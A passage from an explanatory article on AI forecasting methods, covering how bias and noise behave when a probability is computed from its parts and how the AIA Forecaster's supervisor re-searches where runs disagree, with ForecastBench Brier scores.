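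The calculation combines the noise of the parts. If each answer has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, independent of the others, the calculated total has a standard deviation of about nine. Averaging ten runs for each part reduces this to 2.8 points. Asking directly about the whole company 30 times would take the same number of runs and leave a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. But if the direct answers average 35%, that average is 14 points too low, and more runs won't change that. Calculating the total is worthwhile when it replaces a large bias with noise that averaging can reduce.

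The estimates for the parts can also be biased, and these biases add up. If the model gives each of the three ways 25% instead of 20%, the total rises from 49% to 58%. The problem is worse with long lists of unlikely events, because a model that hedges tends to overrate each one. If ten independent events each have a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one will happen is 18%. If the model answers 5% for each, the calculated total is 40%. Support theory describes a similar effect in people, and GPT-5.4's totals of 110% in *OptimismBench* show that a language model's answers for just two parts can add up to more than the whole.

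Independence is a strong assumption as well. If the three ways for the company to fail always occur together, the right total is 20%. If no two of them can occur together, it is 60%. A formula that works in every case is

P(A or B) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B if A does not happen)

This requires a conditional forecast, which Alexander considers a weak point of current AI forecasters.

Computing the whole from its parts can make a forecast worse. Suppose the Bank of England has a 10% chance of cutting its rate if the European Central Bank doesn't cut, and the model estimates this correctly. The right answer for "either bank" is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, so the model's direct answer of 0.35 was off by only 2 percentage points. But the calculation uses the model's biased 0.42 for the European Central Bank instead of 0.30, and gives 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.10 = 0.48. This removes the fallacy but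 raises the error to 11 percentage points.

Doing the arithmetic outside the model is also safer. In one test on stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions and then apply judgment. The answers became much less coherent, but they became more coherent when the researchers put the correct proportions in the prompt.

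### Searching again where the runs disagree

The AIA Forecaster uses disagreement between its runs to guide further research. After the ten runs finish, another copy of the model, the supervisor, reads their reasoning and lists the points on which they differ, such as the base rates they used. The supervisor searches for information to settle these points, writes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

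Alur and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on ForecastBench, before any recalibration:

| How the system combines ten runs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast, without the new searches | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searches again where the runs disagree | 0.1125 |

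Models that read the ten forecasts without searching did worse than the plain mean. The researchers found that these models gave too much weight to unusual opinions, which are often noise. The supervisor did better than the mean because its searches could add evidence that some or all of the runs lacked.

The improvement over the mean was only 0.0015, though, and it may disappear after recalibration. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 both for the recalibrated mean and for the full system, which uses both the supervisor and recalibration. If both figures are right, the supervisor made no measurable difference once the system had corrected for hedging. This may be because settling a disagreement often moves a forecast away from 50%, which recalibration does anyway.

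The supervisor is also unlikely to find a mistake that every run makes, because its searches start from disagreements. In the earlier example of the Nigerian university strike, both runs made the same mistake and gave almost the same forecast, so a supervisor would have no disagreement to resolve. It might still find the error by checking a claim that both runs made, but the procedure gives it no particular reason to do so.

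Using different models for the ten runs should produce more useful disagreements, provided that the models don't share the mistake. Comparing answers to related questions can also reveal errors that all runs share. Ten runs might all give a probability of about 0.42 for the European Central Bank, while ten others all give about 0.35 for "either bank". The runs within each group agree, but at least one of the two means must be wrong, because "either bank" can't be less likely than the European Central Bank alone. A supervisor that saw both groups would have a reason to search again.
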